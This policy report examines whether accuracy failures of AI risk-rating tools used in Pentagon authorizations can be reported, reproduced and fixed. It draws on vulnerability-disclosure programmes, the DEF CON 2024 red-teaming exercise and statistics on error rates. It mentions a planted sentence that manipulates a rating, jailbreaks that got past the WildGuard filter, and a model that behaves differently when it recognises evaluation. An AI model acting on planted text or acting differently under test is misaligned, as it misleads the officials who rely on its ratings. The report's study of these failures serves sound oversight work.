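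*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) reports much worse results on a harder question. The test used a fictional company that Germany's cybersecurity agency created to illustrate its IT-Grundschutz security standard. The models had to decide from the company's documents whether it had met each of 3,497 requirements. GPT-4.1 did best, with 32% right. The company met 2,854 of the requirements, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, but "no" was correct for only 97 requirements. The models could find relevant passages, but they could not reliably determine whether those passages proved that the company had done what they described.

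Those errors were mostly on the cautious side. But when the models decided how much protection each of the company's systems needed, GPT-4.1 set the level too low in 23 cases. Such an error can spread, because the standard passes protection levels from one system to the systems it depends on.

### Why the models get it wrong

**Invented evidence.** Muth and Margraf found that models often listed connections between the company's systems that did not appear in its documents. For example, a model might list a connection between a web server and a particular type of database because such connections are common. This is a serious problem in a risk evaluation because a reviewer can't tell a plausible invented fact from a real one without checking the source.

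**Reading too much into the submitter's account.** Feng and colleagues examined a report of a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The finder had not shown that any data leaked, so the correct rating for harm to confidentiality was "none". But the finder had also mentioned what an attacker might do next, and every model that gave a usable answer rated the harm as high. People who submit bounty reports have a reason to mention such possibilities, because payment usually rises with severity.

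The supplier of a program under evaluation has the opposite incentive. If models follow the submitter's account in both directions, a tool that overrates the severity of bounty reports might underrate the risk of programs that suppliers describe as safe. Feng and colleagues did not test this. Mitropoulos and others, cited by Dahiya and colleagues, came closer when they found that the description attached to a code change can bias a model's security review of it.

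**Sensitivity to wording.** Another of the reports showed that a website let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the eight in the main test, reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. The finder had not claimed this. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate what the finder had shown from what they had claimed, the same model gave 4.2. In an earlier reorganised version, which stated that the finder did not claim a takeover, the score was 2.4, low enough to change the label from Medium to Low.

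This is a single case, and it's debatable which score was right, since the score agreed on Huntr was 8.1. But the added statement was true, and nobody meant to deceive the model. Someone could exploit the same weakness on purpose with a planted sentence like the one in Report 2.

When a report left out a detail, the models that Feng and colleagues tested usually assumed the worst instead of treating the detail as unknown. Two newer Claude models did better when the prompt allowed them to mark an answer as undetermined. For all three reports about software libraries, they marked as undetermined how an attacker would reach the flaw and what privileges the attacker would need. A tool that must always answer "low", "moderate" or "high" hides this doubt from the official.

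**Missing context.** Claude Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server as Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low) because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. Help Net Security points out that such facts are hard to determine from source code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) identifies a related cause of false alarms: tools often stop tracing data before it has passed through all the relevant parts of a program. Conventional scanners have this problem too. Context matters especially for an ATO because, as CSET explains, the decision covers particular people using a system for a particular mission, not the technology alone.

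**Outdated knowledge** is a plausible source of error, but the evidence is indirect. When Jafarikhah and colleagues included a vulnerability's CVE number in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply because the models recalled the published score instead of working it out. A model that relies on memory has no score to recall for a new vulnerability, and it may repeat an old score that has since been corrected.

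Some errors that outsiders could report would be quick to fix. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model's score matched its own answers to the eight questions only 3.4% of the time. The supplier could fix this by having the model answer the questions and using ordinary software to calculate the score from its answers.

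Tests of the model itself can also mislead. Before buying a rating tool, the Department might try it on sample programs with known flaws. If the model recognises the samples as a test, it may behave differently than in ordinary use, making the results a poor guide to its reliability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Reports from ordinary use would help because they describe how the tool behaves when nobody is testing it.

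### Whether a reviewer would notice

An official who reviews the tool's rating might catch the error, but people tend to accept a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. CSET lists this bias among the risks of using AI in authorizations but does not measure it. It also says that assessors rarely have deep expertise in the software, the threats to it, the mission and the Risk Management Framework all at once. An assessor who could not have rated the program alone has little basis for rejecting the tool's rating. CSET still favours more use of AI, partly because the existing process already involves accepting significant risk.

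Early in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in about 90% of 198 reports, according to Tom's Hardware. In a later set of 27 findings with CVE numbers, outside scorers and maintainers agreed with Claude's rating on only 13. The contractors may have been swayed by the model's rating if they saw it first. But they may also have lacked the maintainers' knowledge of how people use the software, maintainers may prefer a lower rating for their own product, and the two sets of findings differed. This is weak evidence of automation bias, but it suggests that a second reader can miss errors that somebody who knows the software would catch.

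Saha and Shukla's system shows the passages behind each judgment. Expert reviewers gave its explanations 4.4 and 4.2 out of 5 for sticking to the evidence. But the first passage it found was enough to support the judgment in only about two-thirds of the cases they examined, so they often had to read further. The study did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors when they could see the passages.

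Automation bias also weakens the case for relying on users to report errors, because an official who accepts a wrong rating won't report it. Most users would have no reason to do what the engineer in Report 3 did and check old ratings against the scans.

### What different outsiders can see

An independent researcher can usually test the public version of a model but not the government's copy, which may have its own instructions, its own documents to search and a restricted network. Some findings about the public version should still apply to the government's copy. The six models in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study came from five developers but shared many errors, so a weakness that appears in several public models is worth checking for in the government's copy.

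But the researcher cannot assume that the tool has the same weakness. Saha and Shukla's results show how much the surrounding software can change what one model gets right. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more generally that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects how models interact with users and their environment. A government copy might avoid a public model's error because its instructions include a rule about stored passwords. It might also have its own errors, for example because its restricted network prevents it from looking up new vulnerabilities.

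The government's copy may not use the same model. Feng and colleagues note that organisations with sensitive vulnerability reports may be limited to models they run themselves. In Saha and Shukla's tests, small models run locally did much worse than larger ones hosted by companies. If a Pentagon tool used a small model for security reasons, tests of a leading public model would make the tool look better than it is.

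A researcher outside the government can therefore report a suspected error, but someone with access has to check it against the actual tool. A disclosure policy that required whoever reports an error to demonstrate it in the government's own copy would exclude nearly all independent researchers.

The suppliers whose programs the tool rates are also outsiders, and they are better placed to find errors because they know how customers use their software, which is often the information the model lacks. The Glasswing maintainers used this knowledge to correct ratings, and their corrections are the most direct evidence that people outside an AI company can find its model's rating errors. But most of the ratings they corrected were too high. A software supplier has much more reason to dispute a rating of dangerous than to report that its program was wrongly rated safe.

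Finding errors that make software look safer than it is therefore falls mostly to people with authorized access. Only they can see ratings for many different programs, compare them with the scans, and notice that the tool understates the risk from a whole class of flaw. Only they can also report problems in the government's setup, such as a scan file that gets cut off before it reaches the model. But they may not be free to send the details to a supplier.

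### The Pentagon's crowdsourced tests

The Department has some experience asking such people to look for errors. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, which held an exercise with a cash bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In January 2025 the office announced the results of another exercise, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence conducted with the military's health agencies.

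More than 200 people took part in the second exercise, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that they compared three language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and running a chatbot that gives medical advice. They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

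That is about four findings per person, from people whose expertise was mostly in medicine, not AI security. It suggests that staff who know a subject well can find many problems in a model's output when asked to look. However, the findings were potential problems, not confirmed ones. The exercise also tested models for uses the military was still considering, so it could not reveal errors that appear only after months of real work.

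The participants were also insiders. The exercise supports HackerOne's claim that users can find errors that matter, but it is not evidence about independent researchers. A similar exercise for a rating tool would need engineers and security assessors with access to real ratings, and would catch only the errors that appeared while it ran.

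## Whether an accuracy failure can be reproduced and judged like a bug

One demonstration proves the portal bug in Report 1, because the bug appears every time. Repeating the demonstration after the fix shows whether the bug is gone.

The engineer in Report 3 can't prove as much with one program. Any rating tool makes some mistakes, so a tool that works as well as its supplier promised could still give a "low" rating to a program with a stored password. The engineer is claiming that the tool makes this mistake too often, and it takes many runs to establish an error rate.

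Cattell and colleagues make the same point about spam filters. People expect a filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use. Even a report of thousands might only lead the supplier to add them to the training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable. Cattell and colleagues also accept that some errors are so bad that a single case is unacceptable. A supplier might reasonably treat a "low" rating for known malware as one of those errors.

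### What the report has to pin down

Nobody else can check a rate unless the finder records:

- the version of the model, and the product through which the finder used it
- the settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering
- the exact inputs, which here means the component lists and scan files
- the number of runs, including those in which the tool was right
- the standard of correctness, meaning the rating each program should have received and who decided that.

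Outsiders often can't establish which version of a model they tested. *FIRE*, a 2026 study of ways to make AI agents more reliable, identified each model only by the provider's route to it and had to assume that the provider did not change the model during the tests. Cattell and colleagues add that once a company fixes a problem in a model it hosts, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. A rating tool could largely avoid this if it printed the model version and a run number on every rating.

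Exact inputs matter because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions in different formulations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of problems a model got right in every formulation was 77.8%. A supplier that retyped or reformatted the engineer's scan file might get a different rating and wrongly conclude that the engineer had made a mistake.

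An AI agent's score can vary between runs even when nothing else changes, so the number of runs matters. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests AI agents on finding the root causes of faults. One agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases in three runs. Another scored between 66% and 71%, so either could look better in a single run. With a stronger model, the share of cases that an agent solved in some runs but not others fell from about a third to 7–8%. Errors in tools built on stronger models may therefore be rarer but easier to reproduce.

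The finder also has to say whether the ratings were too low, as in Report 3, or too high. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that an estimate of either error rate is only as good as the reference answers behind it. The engineer would do best to choose programs whose correct rating nobody would seriously dispute, such as ones with a working administrator password in the code.

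### Six misratings in 20 runs

Suppose the supplier states that its tool underrates 5% of programs with stored passwords. The engineer picks 20 such programs at random and runs each through the tool once. The tool rates six of them "low".

One way to judge this result is to assume that the supplier is right and work out how surprising it would be. Each run then has a 95% chance of a correct rating, so the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The same reasoning, which statisticians call the binomial distribution, gives the chance of every other result:

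| Misratings in 20 runs | Chance if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.03% |

If the supplier's figure were right for these programs, six or more misratings would occur about 3 times in 10,000. Either the engineer has been very unlucky, or the figure is wrong for these programs.

The engineer's best estimate of the true rate is 30%, but 20 runs can't measure it precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a range of plausible rates from a count, runs from roughly 15% to 52%. Over many samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Even the bottom of the engineer's range is about three times the supplier's figure.

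This report would still fail a rule requiring 50% reproducibility, like the one OpenAI applies to hijacked agents. More runs would probably not help, because if the true rate is 30%, the observed rate will tend to settle near 30%. Such a rule may be sensible for limiting a bounty to dependable attacks, but it is a poor test for accuracy failures, because the supplier promised a 5% error rate and the rule excludes any failure that occurs less than half the time. A tool that underrated three in ten programs with stored passwords would be of little use for judging them, yet the supplier could close every report of the problem.

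The calculation assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence, which is why the engineer used 20 different programs. A tool could meet the supplier's promised 5% error rate and still misrate the same one program in 20 every time. Running that program 20 times would produce 20 misratings without contradicting the supplier. Programs from a single company might also share an odd file format and fail together, so 20 of them would be weaker evidence than 20 from different companies.

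Running the tool repeatedly on one program shows whether its rating is stable. Suppose the tool wrongly rates a program "low" in 30% of runs. A triage team member who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing the correct rating, and would need nine tries to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%.

### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer correctly when a question is repeated or varied. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four closely related questions. Under their strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in repeated tries. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of families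 under the strictest measure.

AI agents show a similar gap on longer tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of engineering simulation tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 77.1% on all three, according to *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026). That study had just 17 tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) covers 467 tasks in which an agent must make a series of dependent requests to other software. The 19 models tested each solved 85% to 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but between 42% and 86% on all five. The most capable models' all-five scores were only 2 to 4 points below their average scores, while the small GPT-5.4 mini's was 26 points below. This inconsistency is a particular concern for offices that have to use a small model.

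None of these tests involved risk ratings, and visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, so the figures do not apply to a rating tool. The tests still show why a supplier can't refute Report 3 by running the tool once and getting the right answer, or by quoting a high average score.

The researchers kept a starting question for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it means the scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

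### Reporting the worst of hundreds

A finder can create the same problem without meaning to. Suppose a tool misrates 5% of programs and the finder runs 400 programs through it. About 20 will be misrated. If the finder reports only those 20, the supplier will see errors in all 20 cases.

An honest search can also mislead, because a finder who checks many groups of cases may find one that did worse by chance. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, written by the judges of a 2024 exercise, advised people to break down a model's average score and look for groups where it did worse. That is a good way to find something like Report 3. But suppose a finder tests 300 kinds of weakness, with 20 programs for each, and reports the worst. Even if the true misrating rate is 5% for every kind, there is about a 9% chance that at least one will show six or more misratings. If the finder had tested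 only one kind, the chance would be about 3 in 10,000.

The supplier can address this by rerunning the test on fresh cases, where a chance excess of errors in the finder's sample would be very unlikely to recur. It could run 100 programs with stored passwords that the finder has not used, once each. About five will come out too low if the supplier's figure is right, and about 30 if the engineer's estimate is right. In the second case, the interval for the true rate will narrow to roughly 22% to 40%.

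The supplier could also cheat by choosing easy programs or repeating the test until it liked the result. It should therefore choose the sample before running any tests and keep every result. Cattell and colleagues warn that suppliers might reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot verify, which is one reason they want independent adjudicators.

Most users will notice one odd rating and perhaps complain, but they will never run 20 programs, let alone 300. *Explain Your Code* (2026) shows why such complaints are still useful. An AI examiner questioned 247 students about programs they had written, and the system recorded their grades without anyone reviewing them first. Students filed 23 appeals, which teaching assistants decided by reading the transcripts and the code. Thirteen of the appeals came from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student.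 No student had to prove how often the error occurred, because someone could find it by reading the appeals together and noticing what they had in common.

A supplier could treat Report 3 the same way, accepting a single example as a lead and doing the statistics itself. This would also help independent researchers who cannot run the government's copy of the tool.

### The flaw-reporting exercise at DEF CON in 2024

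*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the fullest public trial of these ideas, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the supplier and judged the reports. OLMo is now long out of date, but the arguments about what counts as a valid report are much less dated.

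In DEF CON's generative AI red-teaming challenge, a valid report had to show that a problem was significant, support it with evidence and demonstrate that it contradicted the system's model card. Some of the card's claims were rates, which one bad answer would not contradict. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account, quotes a promise to refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The judges received 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

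Many participants submitted a single prompt that got past the filter, which would be enough for an ordinary bug. This was the most common reason for rejection. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a finder needs only about 100 guesses on average to catch it misbehaving. After half a day, the judges raised the main bounty for reports that justified a change to the card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. They reviewed all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties.

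Most of those were for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce, so the judges soon excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier. One security engineer objected when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they excluded jailbreaks. After several discussions with them, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter standard.

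The prize for the best single report went to one about an accuracy failure. Its author asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and the model readily described them. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, so he added 12. The judges then changed the model card to warn that the model might give professional advice by accident and that users should not rely on it in place of a qualified professional, but nobody fixed the model during the event.

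Some disputes had little to do with statistics. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. The judges struggled with answers in Japanese and Korean, and eventually required reports in English. They also discovered that the way they had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo did not always refuse. Participants could not see this, and many of their reports partly reflected it. A finder who tests a rating tool will similarly see the behaviour of the whole product, so the supplier's promises need to cover the whole product.

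The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the runs in which the model behaved well. In several cases, spot checks showed that the data did not support the report's argument. But reviewing the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and some needed legal experts. To save time, they did quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed.

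The exercise shows that at least some people used to ordinary bugs can learn to argue from rates within two days. But they had cash prizes, and judges in the same room helped them improve their reports. A supplier that only published an email address would probably receive weaker reports. Most participants also tried to get harmful answers past the filter, so the exercise provides much less evidence about complaints of inaccuracy.

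### What people have tried since

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, the group that hosted the exercise, was dissatisfied with the state of public testing afterwards. He complained that "documentation for what these models are supposed to even do is fragmented", according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. The organisers called for a system like the CVE catalogue to track AI flaws, Axios reported in *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025).

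The organisers of the 2024 exercise had assumed that the tests behind model cards were accurate, but found that faulty tests could give false assurance. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* then announced bounties for errors and gaps in the tests themselves. A finder might show, for example, that a rating tool's supplier had measured its 5% rate only on programs that kept their passwords in a file called "passwords". The rate would be correct for those programs but nearly useless for others.

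In August 2025, OpenAI ran a challenge with a $500,000 prize fund to find new problems in two models whose weights anyone could download (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*). The judges considered reproducibility alongside severity, breadth of harm and novelty (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*). Breadth matters especially for Report 3, where the harm comes from repeating one modest mistake across many programs.

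Google is running a contest until 15 December 2026 that asks the public for everyday questions leading models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to them. A supplier that reran Report 3 would want to hold back some test programs for the same reason. Otherwise it might correct the tool's ratings for the engineer's 20 programs without fixing the underlying weakness.

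These are contests with prizes and closing dates. They show that companies can judge reports of model errors when they assign people to do it, but not that companies would keep doing so for years under an ordinary disclosure policy.

### How serious an error is

Once a supplier has confirmed an error, it must decide how urgently to deal with it. Security teams usually ask what an attacker could do and how easily. Microsoft has a category for attacks that manipulate a model's response to an individual request, and rates their severity partly by how easy they are. CVSS, the scoring system whose eight questions appeared earlier, works similarly.

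Under version 3.1 of CVSS, Report 1 would score about 6.5 out of 10, or Medium. The attacker works over a network, needs only an ordinary account and no help from anyone else, and can read confidential files. Report 2 would also score about 6.5 if the assessor judged the harm to the integrity of the ratings to be high, because the other answers are the same. Report 3 has no attacker, so an assessor who followed the questions literally would enter no harm and get zero. But if a dishonest supplier knew about the blind spot, the answers for Report 3 would match those for Report 2 and the score would rise to about 6.5, even though the tool's behavior would be the same.

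The alternative is to score an error by the decision it affects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed something like this in January 2025 for companies that use AI to support applications for new drugs. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes two factors. "Model influence" is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how bad the results of a wrong decision would be. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* recounts the FDA's example, in which a model decides which patients in a drug trial stay in hospital for monitoring and which go home. Both factors are high because the model decides alone and the drug can have a life-threatening side effect. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs'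 *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

The same two factors, influence and consequence, suit a rating tool well. Under Arrington's plan to grant some authorizations without waiting for a human, the tool's influence would be close to total. If an official reads the rating alongside scans and an independent test, the tool has less influence, and the same error is less serious. The consequence depends on what the rated program does, so a wrong rating matters more for software that controls a weapon than for software that displays a canteen menu.

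The two methods rank the reports quite differently:

| | Scored by exploitability | Scored by the decision affected |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1: another supplier's scans on screen | Medium | Low, because no rating changes |
| Report 2: planted sentence lowers a rating | Medium | High if officials rely mainly on the rating |
| Report 3: stored passwords rated low | None, or Medium if a supplier knows of the pattern | High if officials rely mainly on the rating, and across many programs |

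Neither method is enough alone. Scoring by the decision would put Report 1 at the bottom, although the leaked scans could show attackers where other companies' programs are weak. Scoring by exploitability could leave Report 3 at zero until someone exploited the error it describes. A supplier could score each report both ways and act on the higher result.

Scoring an error by the decision it affects has two practical weaknesses. The supplier may not know how officials use its ratings, so it would need to ask the customer. And if a tool informs only important decisions, nearly every error will look serious, so the triage team can't tell which to handle first. Counting the affected programs helps the team rank errors. If the tool has rated 200 programs with stored passwords, a 5% misrating rate means about 10 wrong ratings and a 30% rate means about 60. Ratings that are too low should also count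 for more than ratings that are too high.

### Knowing what the tool is meant to do

The stranger's invoice counted as a bug without any published promise, because everybody agrees that customers should not read each other's invoices. An accuracy failure has to be judged against what the supplier has stated. The engineer's six misratings in 20 runs were persuasive only because the supplier had stated an error rate of 5%. If the stated rate had been 30%, the tool would have performed exactly as described, and if there had been no stated rate, the supplier could have called almost any number of errors normal. McGregor and colleagues conclude that nobody can show that a system has violated its intended purpose until its supplier has stated that purpose.

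A vague statement is not much better. The DEF CON organisers deliberately claimed that OLMo supported all common uses, which gave participants plenty to attack. When someone showed that its legal advice was bad, the organisers withdrew the claim for that use. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with a supplier listing the uses it has evidence for and treating all others as unsupported. That approach suits a rating tool because its purpose is narrow. Alongside the error rates, the supplier could list the programming languages and scan formats the tool handles and the decisions it is meant to inform.

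The supplier would have an incentive to publish high error rates that it could easily stay below. But buyers can see those rates, and the Pentagon would have good reason to avoid a tool whose maker expected it to miss 30% of programs with stored passwords.

Even a precise statement leaves some room for judgment. The winner at DEF CON asked whether a model advertised as refusing 95% of toxic questions needs a new card if it refuses only 90% of those about left-handed people. Suppose the supplier of the rating tool reruns Report 3 on 100 new programs and finds 10 misratings, when it had promised about five. If the promise were accurate, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, so the promise is probably wrong, though by much less than the engineer thought. Whether a 10% rate is tolerable depends on what else officials check before they approve a program, so the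 supplier can't decide that from its own test results.

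## Whether required disclosure policies lead to fixes at a bearable cost

The US government's own programmes provide the best evidence of whether suppliers would act on reports they had to accept. Civilian agencies must accept outside reports under CISA's 2020 directive, the Pentagon has accepted them since 2016, and defence contractors can join a voluntary programme. These programmes have led to well over a thousand fixes, but nobody has measured how many of the bugs the systems' owners would have found anyway.

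### What the programmes received and fixed

CISA opened a shared reporting platform for civilian agencies in July 2021. Bugcrowd's staff check each report and pass the valid ones to the agency. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023) gives the results up to December 2022.

The DoD Cyber Crime Center, the Pentagon's forensics and cyber agency, runs the Pentagon's disclosure programmes. Its newsletter, *VDP BugBytes* (2026), gives a running total for the Department's own systems. The Center also ran a one-year trial with 41 contractors, which it described in its *DIB-VDP Pilot 2021 Annual Report*, and opened a permanent contractor programme in June 2024. Figures for the permanent programme come from the *Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center Annual Report 2024* and an infographic, *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026).

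| Programme | Period | Reports | Valid (share of reports) | Fixed (share of valid) | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's shared platform | July 2021 to December 2022 | 4,091 | 1,330 (33%) | 1,119 (84%) | 38 days |
| Pentagon's own systems | 2016 to February 2026 | 58,981 | 31,835 (54%) | Not given | Not given |
| Contractor pilot | April 2021 to March 2022 | 1,019 | 403 (40%) | 309 (77%) | 55.5 days |
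| Contractor programme | June to December 2024 | 723 | 301 (42%) | 108 (36%) | Not given |
| Contractor programme | 2025 | 231 | 128 (55%) | 128 or 39 | Not given |

The rows are only roughly comparable. CISA counts a report as valid if its triage team confirmed it and nobody had sent it before, while the Cyber Crime Center counts reports that are "actionable". CISA's average of 38 days presumably covers only bugs that agencies had already fixed, so including the 211 still open would raise it.

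The last row has two figures for fixes because the DoD Cyber Crime Center's publications give different counts. The infographic lists 128 successful fixes and 29 unsuccessful attempts. The annual report for 2025 appears to give only 39 successful fixes, and neither document explains the difference. If 39 is right, contractors fixed the problems in fewer than a third of the valid reports.

CISA's platform grew quickly after its first report. It handled more than 7,000 submissions for 51 agencies in 2023, according to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record (2024).

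These figures show that outsiders find real bugs in government systems and that agencies fix most of the ones CISA's platform passes on. They can't show how much safer the policies made anyone, because there is no comparison group, and an agency's own scanners might have found the same bug a month later. CISA does report that researchers found some vulnerabilities that existing scanning tools had missed and that attackers were already known to exploit. That is good evidence that outsiders add something, though CISA doesn't say how many such cases there were.

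The figures are also very weak evidence about model errors. The contractor programme's most common problems in 2025 were exposed information, insecure design and ways to run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. These are common website weaknesses, like the portal bug in Report 1. An 84% fix rate for such bugs is a poor guide to how often suppliers would correct a rating tool that underrates stored passwords.

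### What an auditor found at the Commerce Department

Most of these figures rely on the programme's own judgment that a bug has been fixed. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) is more informative because the auditors tried to reproduce the bugs themselves.

The Commerce Department published its disclosure policy in March 2021 to comply with CISA's directive. Under the process that began in 2023, the Department had accepted 77 reports. Auditors retested 71 that it had marked as resolved and found that 57 were fully fixed and 14 were not. They reproduced five of the 14 at the reported location, although a contractor had checked and approved the fixes. The other nine bugs were still present elsewhere on the same website. Staff had deliberately fixed only the reported location, and the contractor's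 job did not include looking for other instances.

A rating tool's supplier could easily do the same. If the engineer in Report 3 sent 20 misrated programs, the supplier could correct those 20 ratings and close the report. The tool would still be just as likely to underrate the next program with a stored password.

The Department also missed its own deadlines about 35% of the time after the start of 2023. It allowed 15 days for critical vulnerabilities, 30 for high ones and 60 for medium ones. In 2024 it was late on three of the five critical or high vulnerabilities but only four of the 20 medium ones. The auditors concluded that it wasn't putting the most dangerous bugs first. The shorter deadlines may explain part of that difference, but one critical vulnerability stayed open for 62 days, longer than the limit for a medium one. The average time to resolve a report did improve, from 204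 days in the second quarter of 2023 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2024.

The policy also left out many systems. It listed only 64 websites, although CISA's deadline for covering every internet-accessible system had passed. The auditors found 22 websites missing from the list, as well as more than 500 internet addresses that could be reached without going through a website. The Department had not updated the list since 2022.

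The Department said that a third party owned six of the missing websites, and that CISA's template told agencies to exclude vendors' systems. The auditors answered that the Department still owned the accounts and data on those services. They had found a password to one of the Department's systems on a public third-party site. A researcher who found it first might not have reported it for fear of legal trouble. Disclosure policies for AI rating tools could have the same gap, since several companies may be responsible for parts of one tool.

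These figures come from one department and a small number of reports, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But even with a policy, a paid contractor and written deadlines, a fifth of the Department's "resolved" bugs were still there. A supplier with only a policy would probably do worse.

### Estimates of money saved

Officials have put very different values on these fixes. Nearly all the estimates start from IBM's annual figure for the average cost of a data breach.

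CISA's estimate of savings is the most modest. In its 2022 report, CISA says that if an attacker had exploited just one of the 1,119 fixed vulnerabilities and caused a full breach, the government might have spent $4.35 million on the response. That figure is IBM's average for a single breach, and CISA does not estimate how many breaches the disclosure platform prevented.

Melissa Vice, who directed the Pentagon's programme, estimated that the contractor pilot had saved $61 million, assuming each breach would have cost about $4.3 million, according to AFCEA's *Combating Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Those figures imply that 403 valid reports prevented about 14 breaches. That could be right, but the article does not explain where the 14 comes from.

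The Center's 2024 annual report credits the new contractor programme with saving about $475 billion. This is almost certainly an error for $475 million, the value of 108 fixes at $4.4 million each. Even the smaller figure depends on the assumption that every fixed bug would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost.

Two sources estimate the savings from the same 128 fixes for 2025. The infographic assumes that someone exploits each vulnerability once a year, and gives a range from $2 million, if contractors had detected the attacks early, to $97.7 million, if the attacks had ended in breaches. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a set of slides by Kalka, a director at the Center, puts the savings at about $1.3 billion, which is 128 times IBM's figure of $10.22 million. The highest estimate is about 650 times the lowest.

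Multiplying fixes by the cost of a breach greatly overstates the benefit. Many vulnerabilities are never exploited, and many of those that are cannot expose a whole company's data. On CISA's platform, 79% of the valid reports were of moderate or low severity. A proper estimate would need the probability that an attacker would have exploited each bug before the owner found it another way, which none of these documents gives. The benefit of fixing a rating tool would be even harder to estimate, because the loss depends on what happens to the programs that officials wrongly approved.

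### Whether a policy alone brings reports

CISA's 2022 report has some indirect evidence on whether publishing a policy is enough to attract reports. Agencies received an average of three reports in the quarter before they joined the shared platform and 70 in the quarter after. Valid reports rose from one to 16. The directive had required agencies to publish policies by March 2021, several months before the platform opened, so most of these agencies presumably already had a policy when they were getting three reports a quarter. The Department of Labor said its policy had "hardly received any" attention from researchers until the department joined the platform.

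Unlike a web page, the platform put each agency's policy in front of many people who search for bugs as a job or hobby, and it had staff to read their reports. Some of the increase may have been temporary, as researchers rushed to test new targets. The agencies that joined may also have been the ones ready to handle reports. Even so, the increase is large enough to suggest that a policy nobody promotes will cost little to run but bring in very few useful reports.

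Independent researchers would be hard to attract to a rating tool they cannot use. Promoting the reporting address would matter more among the officials and software suppliers who see the ratings, since many of them may not know it exists.

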